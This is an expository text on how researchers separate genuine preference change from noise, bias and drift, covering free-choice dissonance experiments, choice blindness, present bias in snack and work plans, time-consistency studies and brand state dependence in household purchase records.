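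The same problem affected a 2007 experiment on children and monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, and the researchers compared this with the 50% they expected from stable preferences. But the children may have slightly preferred some stickers to others. There are six possible orders for stickers A, B and C, and choosing A over B leaves three of them: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of the three. Children who follow a stable order would therefore take B a third of the time, and those who sometimes err would take it between a third and half of the time, a range that includes the observed 37%.

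### Difficult choices and easy ones

Dissonance theory predicts that ratings of the chosen and rejected items will spread further apart after a difficult choice than after an easy one, and experiments found this. Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment to test whether noise would produce the same pattern. Ten simulated participants, whose true preferences stayed fixed, rated 80 items on a ten-point scale, chose between pairs and rated the items again. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times. Pairs with equal first ratings produced a clear spread, and pairs more than two points apart produced almost none. If someone rates one item 9 and another 4, their choice is easy to predict, so it adds very little information to the ratings.

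The simulation also reproduced the published finding that most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling when both items were attractive, and from the chosen item's rating rising when both were unattractive. In dissonance theory, this pattern arises because people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good or accepting something bad.

Noise has the same effect for a different reason. Suppose true values average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and rating errors have a standard deviation of 1. Items that someone rates at 8 have true values that average 7.5, because their rating errors tend to be positive. If the person compares two of these items and always picks the one with the higher true value, the chosen item's true value averages about 8 and the rejected item's about 7. When the person rates them again, the chosen item's rating therefore stays about the same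 on average, and the rejected item's falls by about a point. With two items first rated at 3, the chosen item's rating rises by about a point on average and the rejected item's stays about the same.

Errors in the first rating cause the problem, because they make items of unequal value look equal. Errors in the choice reduce the spread, because the choice then reveals less about preferences. Errors in the second rating hide the difference between the items. When Izuma and Murayama increased the errors in both ratings together, the spread grew at first and then shrank, probably because a ten-point scale limits how large an error can be.

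Differences between groups are therefore hard to interpret. Several studies found less spread among Japanese participants than among North Americans, and concluded that the Japanese participants felt less dissonance about personal choices. Chen and Risen point out that these participants may instead have rated more consistently, or based their choices less on personal taste. Either would reduce the spread without any difference in dissonance.

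### Rating twice before choosing

Chen and Risen's remedy was a control group that makes the same choice after the second rating. This choice reveals just as much about preferences but comes too late to affect the ratings. If choosing changes preferences, people who choose before the second rating should show a larger spread than this group.

In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The spread averaged 2.20 ranks in the first group and 1.75 in the second. Both figures were well above zero, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance. The second group had moved their eventual choice up the ranking before they knew they would be asked to choose. Psychologists had inferred from a well-known finding, that amnesic patients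 show a spread, that people need not remember a choice for it to change their preferences. Chen and Risen's result undermines that inference, because it shows that a spread can appear before people have made the choice.

A researcher using Brehm's traditional comparison would have reported a change in preference from the same data. The 28 people who chose their 7th-ranked print before re-ranking moved it 1.36 ranks further ahead of the 9th, while across all 40 people in the control group it lost 0.1 of a rank against the 9th. The difference is statistically significant. But the 29 people in the control group who later chose their 7th-ranked print had moved it 1.14 ranks further ahead before choosing it.

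The choices in this experiment may have mattered too little to cause dissonance, because each person made twelve and received only one of the posters. In a second experiment, 100 students made one critical choice, knowing they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. This time the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06), so choosing may have accounted for about half of the spread.

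### The mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a theorem that, under their assumptions, people with stable preferences will always show a positive spread on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is false. Chen and Risen assumed in their proof that if the first ratings of two items differ by some amount, the second ratings will differ by the same amount on average. But a large gap in the first ratings is usually partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink in the second.

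In the counterexample, one item's true value is 1, 2 or 3 and the other's is 2, 3 or 4, and a rating can be wrong by at most one point. If the first ratings are 0 and 5, the true values must be 1 and 4, so later ratings will differ by 3 on average. Someone who picks the better item will have an average spread of 3 − 5, or −2.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal, provided that errors at different stages are independent and equal ratings don't always mean equal values. In simulations on a scale from 1 to 19, they find positive spreads for small gaps and negative ones for gaps of two points or more. They agree that the free-choice design is flawed, because a valid measure would give zero for people whose preferences are stable, but they think the old experiments are informative. If noise were the whole explanation, they argue, researchers should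 often have found negative spreads, unless they left those results unpublished.

This defence is not very strong, since most of the old experiments used closely matched items, for which noise alone gives a positive spread. The mistaken step also made little difference in Chen and Risen's own data. Across all the control participants, the gap between the 7th and 9th prints went from 2 ranks to about 1.9 in the first experiment and hardly changed in the second, with standard errors of about half a rank. The spread in the control groups is direct evidence that the flaw can produce a false effect in practice, whether or not it always must.

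### Choices that reveal nothing about preferences

Another remedy is to have people make a choice that cannot depend on what they like. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between two that had supposedly flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen had shown only nonsense strings. The experimenters then told participants which destination they had "chosen". Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose, but ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. Because the choices did not reflect real preferences, participants could not have been systematically choosing destinations they had rated too low and rejecting ones they had rated too high.

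In 2012 Alós-Ferrer and three co-authors took two equally rated items and paired one with a better item and the other with a worse one, so that participants would probably reject the first and choose the second. If a participant chose differently, the researchers dropped those items from the main analysis. Izuma and Murayama point out that this again selects items by what people chose. In a more reliable additional analysis, the researchers kept every item and treated it as chosen or rejected according to the original plan, whatever the participant did. They still found a change in preferences, but could not measure its size accurately because participants had rejected some of the "chosen" items.

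In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) gave people false feedback about their choices. Forty participants looked at fifteen pairs of photographs and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps, even counting the ones they mentioned after the experiment.

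When participants saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap and 57% of the time if there had. At the end, when they rated each face on its own, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a ten-point scale if there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points higher if there had. The experimenters picked the pairs to swap at random, so selection cannot explain the difference.

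People also spent longer looking at the face they had rejected if the experimenter handed them its photo, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, some participants held the photo of the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for participants who had experienced a swap. Familiarity therefore seems to explain at most part of the effect.

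These are large effects, but Johansson and colleagues analysed 240 choices by 40 people as if they were independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants had also just explained aloud why they liked the swapped face, and may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said. Even if their later answers were sincere, it isn't clear that θ changed. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, in which people treat a choice they believe they made as evidence of what they like. If that theory is right, the card trick gave participants false information about their own tastes, and they updated their estimates as any learner would.

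### How much change is left

The effect is smaller in corrected experiments than in the original ones. Izuma and Murayama combined the four results available to them and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 uncorrected studies had found 0.61.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, supported a real effect. They found no evidence that it was an illusion caused by journals publishing mostly positive results. However, tests for this bias often compare small studies with large ones, and these studies averaged only about 51 participants each, so the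 tests may have missed it.

*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment, which found no evidence that choices change preferences. Participants chose between gambles for real money. One gamble, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see it first beside either an obviously worse gamble or an obviously better one. The worse gamble might have the same prizes but a lower chance of the £4.70. Nearly everyone therefore chose the original gamble in the first case and rejected it in the second. Participants then chose between the same gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

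Each person made eight of these later choices. On average, those who had chosen the original gambles earlier picked them 6.05 times, those who had rejected them 6.02 times, and a separate group who had never seen them before 6.06 times. The main analysis covered 586 people, which gave it about a 75% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Enisman and colleagues' average. It left out 132 people who had picked an obviously worse gamble at least once, but including them made no real difference.

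This is good evidence that simply choosing something does not make people want it more, at least when the options are gambles with known odds. It is weaker evidence against dissonance, since nobody has to give up anything attractive when one gamble is plainly better. Alós-Ferrer and Granic treat choices that involve such a sacrifice as a separate question. The use of money may not explain why the effect disappeared. Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, reported that choosing between equally valued snacks changed how much people would pay for them, in experiments where some of the snacks were for sale at an auction.

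The largest recent test of dissonance theory used a different design, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that their opinions will move further towards the essay's position if they feel free to refuse to write it. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories, and its main analyses did not support the prediction. This weakens dissonance as an explanation of the free-choice results, but the study did not directly test whether choosing changes preferences. In *When replication fails*, the replicators (Sleegers et al., 2024) likewise describe other designs as possible sources of evidence for the theory.

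### Noise, drift and the control group

Chen and Risen's control group removes the effect of noise from the comparison, but also the effect of preference drift unrelated to choosing. Even if the students had ranked the prints without error, their tastes could have shifted between the two rankings. Someone who had come to like their 9th print better would have moved it up and later picked it, so the control group would still have shown a positive spread. Comparing the two groups can therefore show how much change the choice caused, but not whether the rest was noise or drift.

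The older ranking could help to separate errors in ranking from random drift in tastes. If rankings contain errors, both rankings together should predict a choice better than the latest one alone. But if rankings are exact and tastes drift at random, only the latest should matter. Chen and Risen concluded from their first control group that the older ranking did improve the prediction, so the changes could not all be drift.

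Their figures do not support that conclusion. Everyone first ranked the 7th print above the 9th. Of the 31 people who kept that order in the second ranking, 28 went on to choose the 7th print. Of the 9 who reversed it, 8 chose the 9th. In both groups, about 90% of people followed their latest ranking. Nine people are too few to show that the older ranking didn't help predict the choice, but the data are compatible with a good deal of real drift in preferences within a single session.

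An assistant that collects ratings and takes orders could repeat the original mistake by inferring that ordering from a restaurant makes users like it more, because they rate it higher afterwards. Those users chose the restaurant partly because they already liked it more than their first rating implied. The assistant could check this with users who had rated the restaurant twice before first ordering from it. Or it could randomly recommend one of two equally rated restaurants and compare later ratings by which one it recommended. It would need to include users who ignored the recommendation, because leaving them out would again select users by their choices.

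These checks work on groups but are much less useful for a single user. Izuma and Murayama used data from an earlier brain-imaging experiment to estimate that the traditional spread explains only about 28% of the variation between people in how much their preferences really changed.

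## Experiments in which people revise an earlier plan

Researchers can also ask people to make the same choice twice, once in advance and once on the day. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week at a stated time of day. The options were an apple, a banana, or an unhealthy snack such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later the researchers asked again, without mentioning the first choice. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing fruit fell from about 50% to less than 20%. Random error alone would not produce this pattern, because with fixed preferences and a fixed β, about as many people would switch one way as the other.

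Hunger explains some of the choices, because people let their current appetite influence what they chose for next week. Among people due to receive their snack just after lunch, 44% of those who were hungry when they planned chose something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. But many people switched even when their appetite was about the same both times. Of the people who had planned to have fruit, 9 of the 11 who chose in the late afternoon both times changed their minds, as did 23 of the 37 who chose after lunch both times.

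The usual explanation is *present focus*, a systematic bias towards whatever is enjoyable now. Economists describe it with the quasi-hyperbolic model, in which a person values a series of experiences at

u₀ + φ · (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is the enjoyment now, u₁ the enjoyment one period from now, and so on. The number δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay, and φ is the present-focus parameter, which reduces the weight on all future enjoyment. Economists usually write this parameter as β, but φ avoids confusion with the rationality coefficient.

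In an example from Read and van Leeuwen, a healthy snack is worth 25 in the period when the person gets it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy snack is worth 100 in each. Suppose φ is 0.5 and δ is 1. If the person gets the snack now, the healthy one is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. If the person gets it one period later, φ applies to both periods, so the healthy one is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The person therefore plans to eat the healthy snack but later takes the unhealthy one, although neither has become more or less enjoyable. With these numbers, anyone with a φ below 0.75 would do the same.

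### A consistent person who usually switches

A person with no present focus can also plan to eat fruit and then usually choose chocolate. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) gives an example in which tastes on the day depend on how the person feels. With probability 80%, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more than the healthy one. With probability 20%, the person feels gorged and craves something cleansing, and the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less. Its expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should plan to have the healthy snack, then switch to the unhealthy one 80% of the time.

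This can closely reproduce the results in Amsterdam. Suppose 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and 62% do. All of the first group and a fifth of the second plan to have the healthy snack, which makes about 50% of people. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged take it, so about 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. In the real study, about 35% switched to an unhealthy snack and 2.5% to a healthy one. The 2021 working paper gives 38% as the model's share of people who switch to the unhealthy snack, but a fifth of the uncertain people turn out to feel gorged and keep to their plan.

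Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem is that, when preferences are *single-peaked*, revisions rule out a consistent person whose tastes are subject to shocks only if, for some pair of options, the ranking on the day is always the reverse of the ranking in advance. Single-peaked preferences apply to options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do this week. Each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Any choice between two options counts as single-peaked. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the person's full advance ranking. If the analyst knows only part of it, a chain of rankings that leads back to its starting point can also rule out consistency.

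The theorem holds because choices show which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Suppose that on the day, the person prefers chocolate by an amount 1 with probability 1 − p, and fruit by an amount G with probability p. Planning to have fruit makes sense if pG is greater than 1 − p. If p is 20%, G must be above 4. If p is 1%, G must be above 99, which is implausible for a snack, but no choice between fruit and chocolate can contradict it. Some value of G justifies the plan unless p is zero.

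With more than two options, changing the values to explain one ranking might alter another. Single-peaked preferences avoid this problem. An analyst can start with the option that the person ranked last in advance. Unless that option always beats some other option on the day, the analyst can lower its average value as far as necessary without changing any ranking on the day or any other option's average value. The analyst can then set it aside and repeat the step with the remaining options.

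Options with no natural order, such as different dishes, allow a slightly stricter test. Strack and Taubinsky give an example with six options in which no pair always reverses, but the person prefers a random draw from three of them to a random draw from the other three in advance, and has the opposite preference in every possible state on the day. No consistent person could have these preferences. However, this test cannot reject consistency if every option is sometimes the person's favourite on the day. The Boltzmann model gives every option some chance of being chosen, so if its randomness comes from taste shocks, no plan could rule out consistency.

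The snack study is far from meeting the theorem's condition. Between 18% and 38% of those who had planned to have fruit still chose it, depending on how hungry they were. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind in which a ranking always reversed.

Present focus still explains the general pattern better than taste shocks do. The taste-shock explanation has to assume that people crave fruit rarely but intensely and chocolate often but mildly. Explaining most other studies this way would require similar assumptions, because their participants also tend to revise their plans towards more immediate gratification. Strack and Taubinsky accept that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But their result means that the share of people who switch is a poor measure of how much present focus they have.

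### One set of choices, many estimates

In many experiments, people divide a job between two dates, first in advance and again when the first date arrives. Economists use the revisions to estimate φ. Strack and Taubinsky show how much the estimate depends on assumptions about taste shocks, using made-up data that resemble the results of an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. In these data, a person plans to do half of the work at each date. When the first date comes, they do 45% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The analyst knows that the unpleasantness of doing a share x of the work is proportional to x³, but not how the unpleasantness of a given share varies or when the person finds out about it.

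| What the person finds out on the first date | Estimate of φ |
|---|---|
| How unpleasant the work is now and how unpleasant it will be later, which are unrelated | 0.67 |
| Only how unpleasant it will be later, having known the rest in advance | 1.11 |
| Only how unpleasant it is now, which is unrelated to later | 0.41 |
| Only how unpleasant it is now, which partly carries over to later | 0.15 |
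| Only how unpleasant it is now, which carries over and grows | 8.17 |

All five sets of assumptions fit the data perfectly, including the first, which is the one economists usually make. An estimate below 1 means present focus and an estimate above 1 means the opposite, so the same choices could come from someone who cares almost only about today or someone who cares far more about the future.

The last three rows follow from one formula. Let ρ be the percentage by which the later cost rises when the cost now rises by 1%. For these data, the formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's supplement to the published article reduce to

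log φ = −0.4 + 0.5 · (ρ + 1) / (ρ − 1)

Setting ρ to 0 gives 0.41, setting it to 0.5 gives 0.15, and setting it to 1.5 gives 8.17.

The estimates differ so much because the plan depends on how unpleasant the work is on average, and a few very unpleasant days raise that average a lot. When ρ is 0.5, those days mostly raise the average unpleasantness of working now. Working now is therefore easier on a typical day than the average used in the plan, and a consistent person would do about 68% of the work now. Someone who does only 45% seems strongly focused on the present. When ρ is 1.5, the same days raise the average unpleasantness of working later by even more. On a typical day, a consistent person would then postpone most of the work and do only about 22% now. Someone who does 45% seems to care too much about the future.

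The two extreme estimates require the work to be more than seven times as unpleasant as usual about one day in six, which would be strange. They also depend on the steep cost curve, since the same two assumptions give 0.56 and 1.53 if costs rise with x² instead. But the less extreme assumptions in the table still give estimates from 0.41 to 1.11, and the real data leave a similar range. Even after dropping the most extreme 20% of individual estimates from Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, Strack and Taubinsky find that any φ from 0.66 to 1.12 is possible.

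An economist could avoid the problem by assuming that tastes don't change between the two dates, so that every revision reflects a person's own φ. People who revise their plans once should then revise them in the same way the next time. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between people's revisions on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation. Either taste shocks or random error could account for much of the rest.

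Ordinary records of choices, without a stated plan for comparison, are even less informative about φ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any values of φ and δ, some set of preferences explains such a record perfectly. An analyst can usually identify both numbers if they know of circumstances that affect only the future value of a choice. But φ and δ have such similar effects on choices that a realistic amount of data gives a good estimate of their product and poor estimates of each one. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for evidence closer to an actual reversal, such as a person's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

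### Prices and commitments

Researchers can measure present focus more reliably if they also ask how much each option is worth in something whose value does not change between the two dates. Strack and Taubinsky call this pricing out the options. Suppose someone says a week ahead that they would give up $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would give up $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20% chance that they would give up $5 to get the healthy one. In every case they would pay at a later date. On the day, the healthy snack is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more on average. This person is inconsistent, because a consistent person's average would equal the $1 they offered in advance.

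The prices work because they measure the strength of each preference. With choices alone, the analyst could assume any strength. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at both dates, whether or not they are hungry. This is reasonable for a few dollars payable much later, but less so for large sums if the person's income might change in the meantime. Work due in a year could replace money as the fixed option, because people are unlikely to learn much about that work in a week.

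Augenblick and Rabin used this approach by asking people how much pay they wanted for extra work. When people are asked in advance, both the work and the pay are in the future, so φ affects them equally. When they are asked on the day of the work, only the pay is in the future, so people with present focus ask for more, on average 1/φ times as much. If φ is 0.8, an average demand of $10 in advance becomes $12.50 on the day.

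Pricing can separate present focus from changes in taste that people anticipate correctly, but not from changes that surprise them. The theory assumes that people know how likely each taste shock is, so someone who is too optimistic about their future tastes also counts as inconsistent. An unexpected drift in everyone's preferences could also make the two prices differ. If a news report about pesticides put the whole office off fruit that week, the average price of the healthy snack would fall, and the researchers might attribute the fall to present focus.

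Economists have also looked for present focus by offering commitment contracts, which let people give up some of their later options. A consistent person gains nothing from such a contract, and in the snack example would rather stay free to switch. But many people with present focus would refuse one too. Suppose someone knows that four times in five they will eat chocolate against their better judgement, losing 1 each time, and that the fifth time they will need it and gain 5. A ban on chocolate would prevent an average loss of 0.8 but also an average gain of 1, so they would turn it down. Others turn down contracts because they don't realise they will give in.

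Some people also sign up for commitment contracts by mistake, because these decisions are noisy too. Strack and Taubinsky conclude that data on commitments can narrow the range of possible values of φ but can't pin down a single value, because the analyst still doesn't know what shocks people expected. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, estimates of φ were lower on average for people who wanted commitment, which is some evidence that present focus is a real and lasting difference between people. But the data on commitments did not narrow the range by much.

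Biases other than present focus could also make people revise a plan. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025) reports that people plan to keep taking a risk after gains and to stop after losses, but then do the opposite. It also reports that more of them accept the risk if they can commit to their original plan, so commitments can appeal to people even when their plans have nothing to do with immediate pleasure.

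### Impatience that changes with the calendar

Most research on present focus assumes that people's attitude to waiting stays the same from one month to the next. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested this assumption with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. He asked for three amounts:

- the smallest payment in a week that the student would take instead of $100 today
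- the smallest payment in five weeks that the student would take instead of $100 in four weeks
- four weeks later, the smallest payment in a week that the student would take instead of $100 that day

The students gave the first two answers in one session. If they match, the student's preferences are *stationary*, meaning only the wait between the two payments matters, not how far off they both are. If the second and third match, the student is *time consistent*, because both answers concern the same payments on the same dates. If the first and third match, the student's preferences are *time invariant*, meaning they do not depend on the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third.

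A second experiment used a gap of five weeks, and the students did not know that they would answer the same kind of question again. The table shows how many students had each pattern.

| Which answers matched | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| First and third only (time invariant) | 10% | 10% |
| First and second only (stationary) | 21% | 20% |
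| Second and third only (time consistent) | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the second were time consistent. These figures rise to 60% and 56% if answers that differ by $1 count as a match.

Someone with present focus but otherwise stable preferences should give the same first and third answers and a lower second one. Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment did so, and 5 of the 59 in the second. Many more were stationary but inconsistent, meaning that they showed no sign of present focus in the first session but wanted a different amount for waiting a week when asked a month later. An experiment with only one session would have classed them as consistent.

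Participants' impatience may have changed because their circumstances did. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in the first or third set of questions, and 21 of them answered the two sets differently. Halevy suggests they were short of cash at the time. If so, they had a temporary need for money that the experimenter couldn't see, and their underlying preferences may have been stable.

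Noise could also account for many of the mismatches, since each student answered each set of questions only once per session. But if everyone had fixed, stationary preferences and made independent errors of the same size each time, the three groups with exactly one match should be about equally common. Across both experiments, the stationary group has 37 students and the other two have 18 each. Under those assumptions, a difference this big would occur less than 1% of the time. Answers from the same day therefore resembled each other more than answers from different months. Preference drift would explain this, but so would a temporary shortage of cash, or students repeating their first answer a few minutes later.

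The experiment is weaker evidence about food or work than about money. Students who receive $100 today need not spend it today, so even someone who strongly favours the present might wait a week for a few dollars more. Augenblick and colleagues found fewer reversals when people chose between payments than when they divided up work. Halevy thinks this may be because the two parts of the study used different procedures.

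### The same question three times in a row

Researchers can repeat a question immediately to find out how much people's answers vary when their tastes have no time to change. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between the two gambles in each of a series of pairs. In one pair, the first gamble paid $1.90 with probability 75% and $3.85 otherwise, and the second paid $0.80 or $4.70 with equal probability. In one part of the experiment, the same pairs came up several times among other questions, without warning. In another part, each question came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students this beforehand.

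When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions were consecutive. Almost all of the changes were on hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. On each of these questions, between 33% and 48% of students varied their answers over three consecutive repetitions. Adamo and Coricelli repeated the experiment in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* and found that 84% of students changed an answer when the repetitions were far apart and 65% did when they were consecutive.

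Preference drift is unlikely to explain changes within a minute or so. Exploration is unlikely too, because students didn't learn the results of any gamble until the end. Most of those who varied their answers said they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk, although only one randomly chosen question counted towards their pay. At least once, 29% of students paid a small fee to have a simulated coin choose for them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) note in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that students spent a long time on the first of three consecutive repetitions and almost none on the others, as if carrying out a plan.

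A wish to vary one's choices is therefore another possible reason for inconsistent behaviour, alongside error, bias, exploration and drift. It probably isn't the only reason, even in this experiment. About 23% of students varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, as they would if they made errors or their tastes shifted over the session. Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that they cannot rule out tastes that fluctuate from one question to the next. Telling students that a question will come up three times may also encourage them to give different answers.

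These results give a rough idea of how many changed answers to expect in experiments like Halevy's. In a separate test, Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question about payments at different dates three times in a row, and 34% varied their answers. When three answers to a two-way choice are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs differ, so comparing two answers at random would have shown a change for about 23% of people, even though their tastes had no time to shift.

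In the snack study, 37% of people changed their choice, but nearly all changed it in the same direction, which a taste for variety would not explain. Halevy's results are less clear. In his main experiment, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students became more impatient than they had planned and 24 became less impatient, a split that chance could produce. Some of them may have changed their answers for the same reasons as the students who changed theirs within a minute. Asking each question twice in the same session would have shown how many.

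## Long records of shoppers and laboratory animals

Most experiments follow people for an hour or two or three sessions. Supermarkets and laboratories keep much longer records of the many choices a single household or mouse makes over hours or years. Economists have used shopping records to study why households tend to buy the brand they bought last time.

A household that buys the same brand twice may always have preferred it. Or the first purchase may have made the household like the brand more, which economists call *state dependence*. Some other influence may have lasted long enough to favour the brand both times, such as a visiting relative's tastes or a drift in the household's own tastes that the first purchase didn't cause. The household may also still be learning which brand it likes, or may pick up the familiar carton to avoid searching the shelf.

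### Habit or a stable favourite

The standard model gives brand j at time t the utility

u_jt = v_j − k · p_jt + h · L_jt + e_jt

Here v_j is the household's lasting preference for the brand, p_jt is the price and k is the household's sensitivity to price. L_jt is 1 if j was the last brand the household bought and 0 otherwise, so h measures state dependence. The last term, e_jt, is a taste shock. With independent Gumbel shocks, this is the Boltzmann model plus a term for the last purchase.

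Suppose half of all households buy Tropicana orange juice 80% of the time and Minute Maid otherwise, while the other half do the reverse. If h is zero, two consecutive purchases by the same household match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Suppose instead that every household likes the two brands equally and h is 0.75. Consecutive purchases again match 68% of the time, so the match rate alone cannot distinguish a stable favourite from state dependence.

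Comparing purchases further apart can help distinguish stable favourites from state dependence. With stable favourites, a purchase matches the one two purchases later 68% of the time, the same rate as for consecutive purchases. With state dependence, the rate falls to 0.68² + 0.32², or 56%, because the effect of each purchase wears off. But passing influences and preference drift also make distant purchases match less often. To rule those out, an analyst needs an outside event that makes the household switch brands.

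A temporary discount can do this. Suppose a household prefers Tropicana by 0.5 and h is 1. At equal prices, it buys Tropicana 82% of the time if it bought Tropicana last. If a discount then leads it to buy Minute Maid once, it has a 62% chance of buying Minute Maid again on the next trip, even if the price has gone back up. Without state dependence, it would return to its usual pattern at once.

### Orange juice and margarine

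In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) applied this idea to purchases that the research company AC Nielsen recorded in an American city between 1993 and 1995. They studied 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought tub margarine, with an average of nine or ten purchases per household. When a household bought an orange juice other than its favourite, that juice was on discount nearly 60% of the time.

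After buying Minute Maid at a discount, households bought it again 74% of the time, although it made up only 43% of all purchases. For Tropicana, the figures were 83% and 57%. State dependence could explain these gaps, but so could existing preferences, since households that buy Minute Maid at a discount probably liked it more than average to begin with.

Dubé and colleagues therefore gave each household its own brand preferences, price sensitivity and h. Earlier studies had assumed that these values follow a normal distribution across households, but preferences for Shedd's margarine had two peaks, because some households strongly preferred it and others thought it no better than other spreads. A model with a single normal distribution may fit both groups poorly. It can then overestimate h, because a larger h would also explain why some households keep buying Shedd's. Dubé and colleagues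 combined five normal distributions and found that ten did no better.

Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, in a form that penalises needless complexity. Adding h raised the score by 94 points for orange juice and by at least 24 for margarine, where the gain is uncertain because the paper prints two values for one of the scores. A gain of 24 points means that the model with h makes the observed purchases about 26 billion times more probable.

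As a check, Dubé and colleagues shuffled the order of each household's purchases. This preserves stable favourites but destroys any effect of the last purchase, so h should no longer improve the score. It didn't for margarine, but for orange juice the model with h still scored 25 points better than the model without it, about a quarter of the original gain. They treat the two scores as roughly equal, but the difference suggests that h was also picking up some stable differences between households.

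#### Persistent influences

Past prices should affect what a household buys today if state dependence explains repeat purchases, because they affected which brand the household bought last, but not if passing influences explain them. Adding the prices at the last purchase to a model without h raised the score by 58 points for margarine and 139 for orange juice. Dubé and colleagues acknowledge that this could also happen if people use past prices to predict future ones and time their purchases accordingly.

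They also compared habits that began with a discount with habits that began at the normal price. They reasoned that discounts are unrelated to the passing influences on a household, so a purchase caused by a discount should have a lasting effect only if there is state dependence. The estimates of h were almost the same in both cases for orange juice, and slightly lower after a discount for margarine. This test is weaker than it seems, because the households that respond to a Minute Maid discount are more likely to be those already leaning towards Minute Maid that month, and they would tend to buy it again even if the purchase changed nothing. Psychologists made a similar mistake when they treated choices as a cause of preferences that the choices had only revealed.

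#### Search and learning

Dubé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which shoppers took an average of 13 seconds to choose after entering the aisle, and only 11% examined more than one product. If people buy the same brand again to avoid searching, a prominent display of a rival brand should weaken the habit. Displays increased sales of the displayed orange juice but made almost no difference to h. Margarine displays were too rare to test.

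Learning should make h shrink as a household gains experience with a brand. Dubé and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they compared shoppers over 35 with younger ones, or when they let h depend on how many times the household had already bought the brand. These were familiar products that most households had probably tried before the records began, so the result is weak evidence about new products.

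The number of past purchases predicted choices very well when the researchers added it to the model as a separate influence. It raised the score by about 250 points for margarine and 170 for orange juice, far more than the last brand bought had. Dubé and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly, because the count adds new information to the model. A high count may simply identify a household's stable favourite, but a habit that builds up over many purchases, or a slow drift in taste, could also produce this result. A model that includes only the last purchase cannot separate these explanations.

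They conclude that purchases do change later utility. Dividing h by k gives the effect in dollars. For the median household, having bought a brand last time added $0.44 to its value for margarine (28% of the average price) and $0.56 for orange juice (21%). The effect varied widely among households, with a tenth valuing the last margarine brand at an extra $0.07 or less and another tenth at an extra $2.69 or more.

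### Where the record begins

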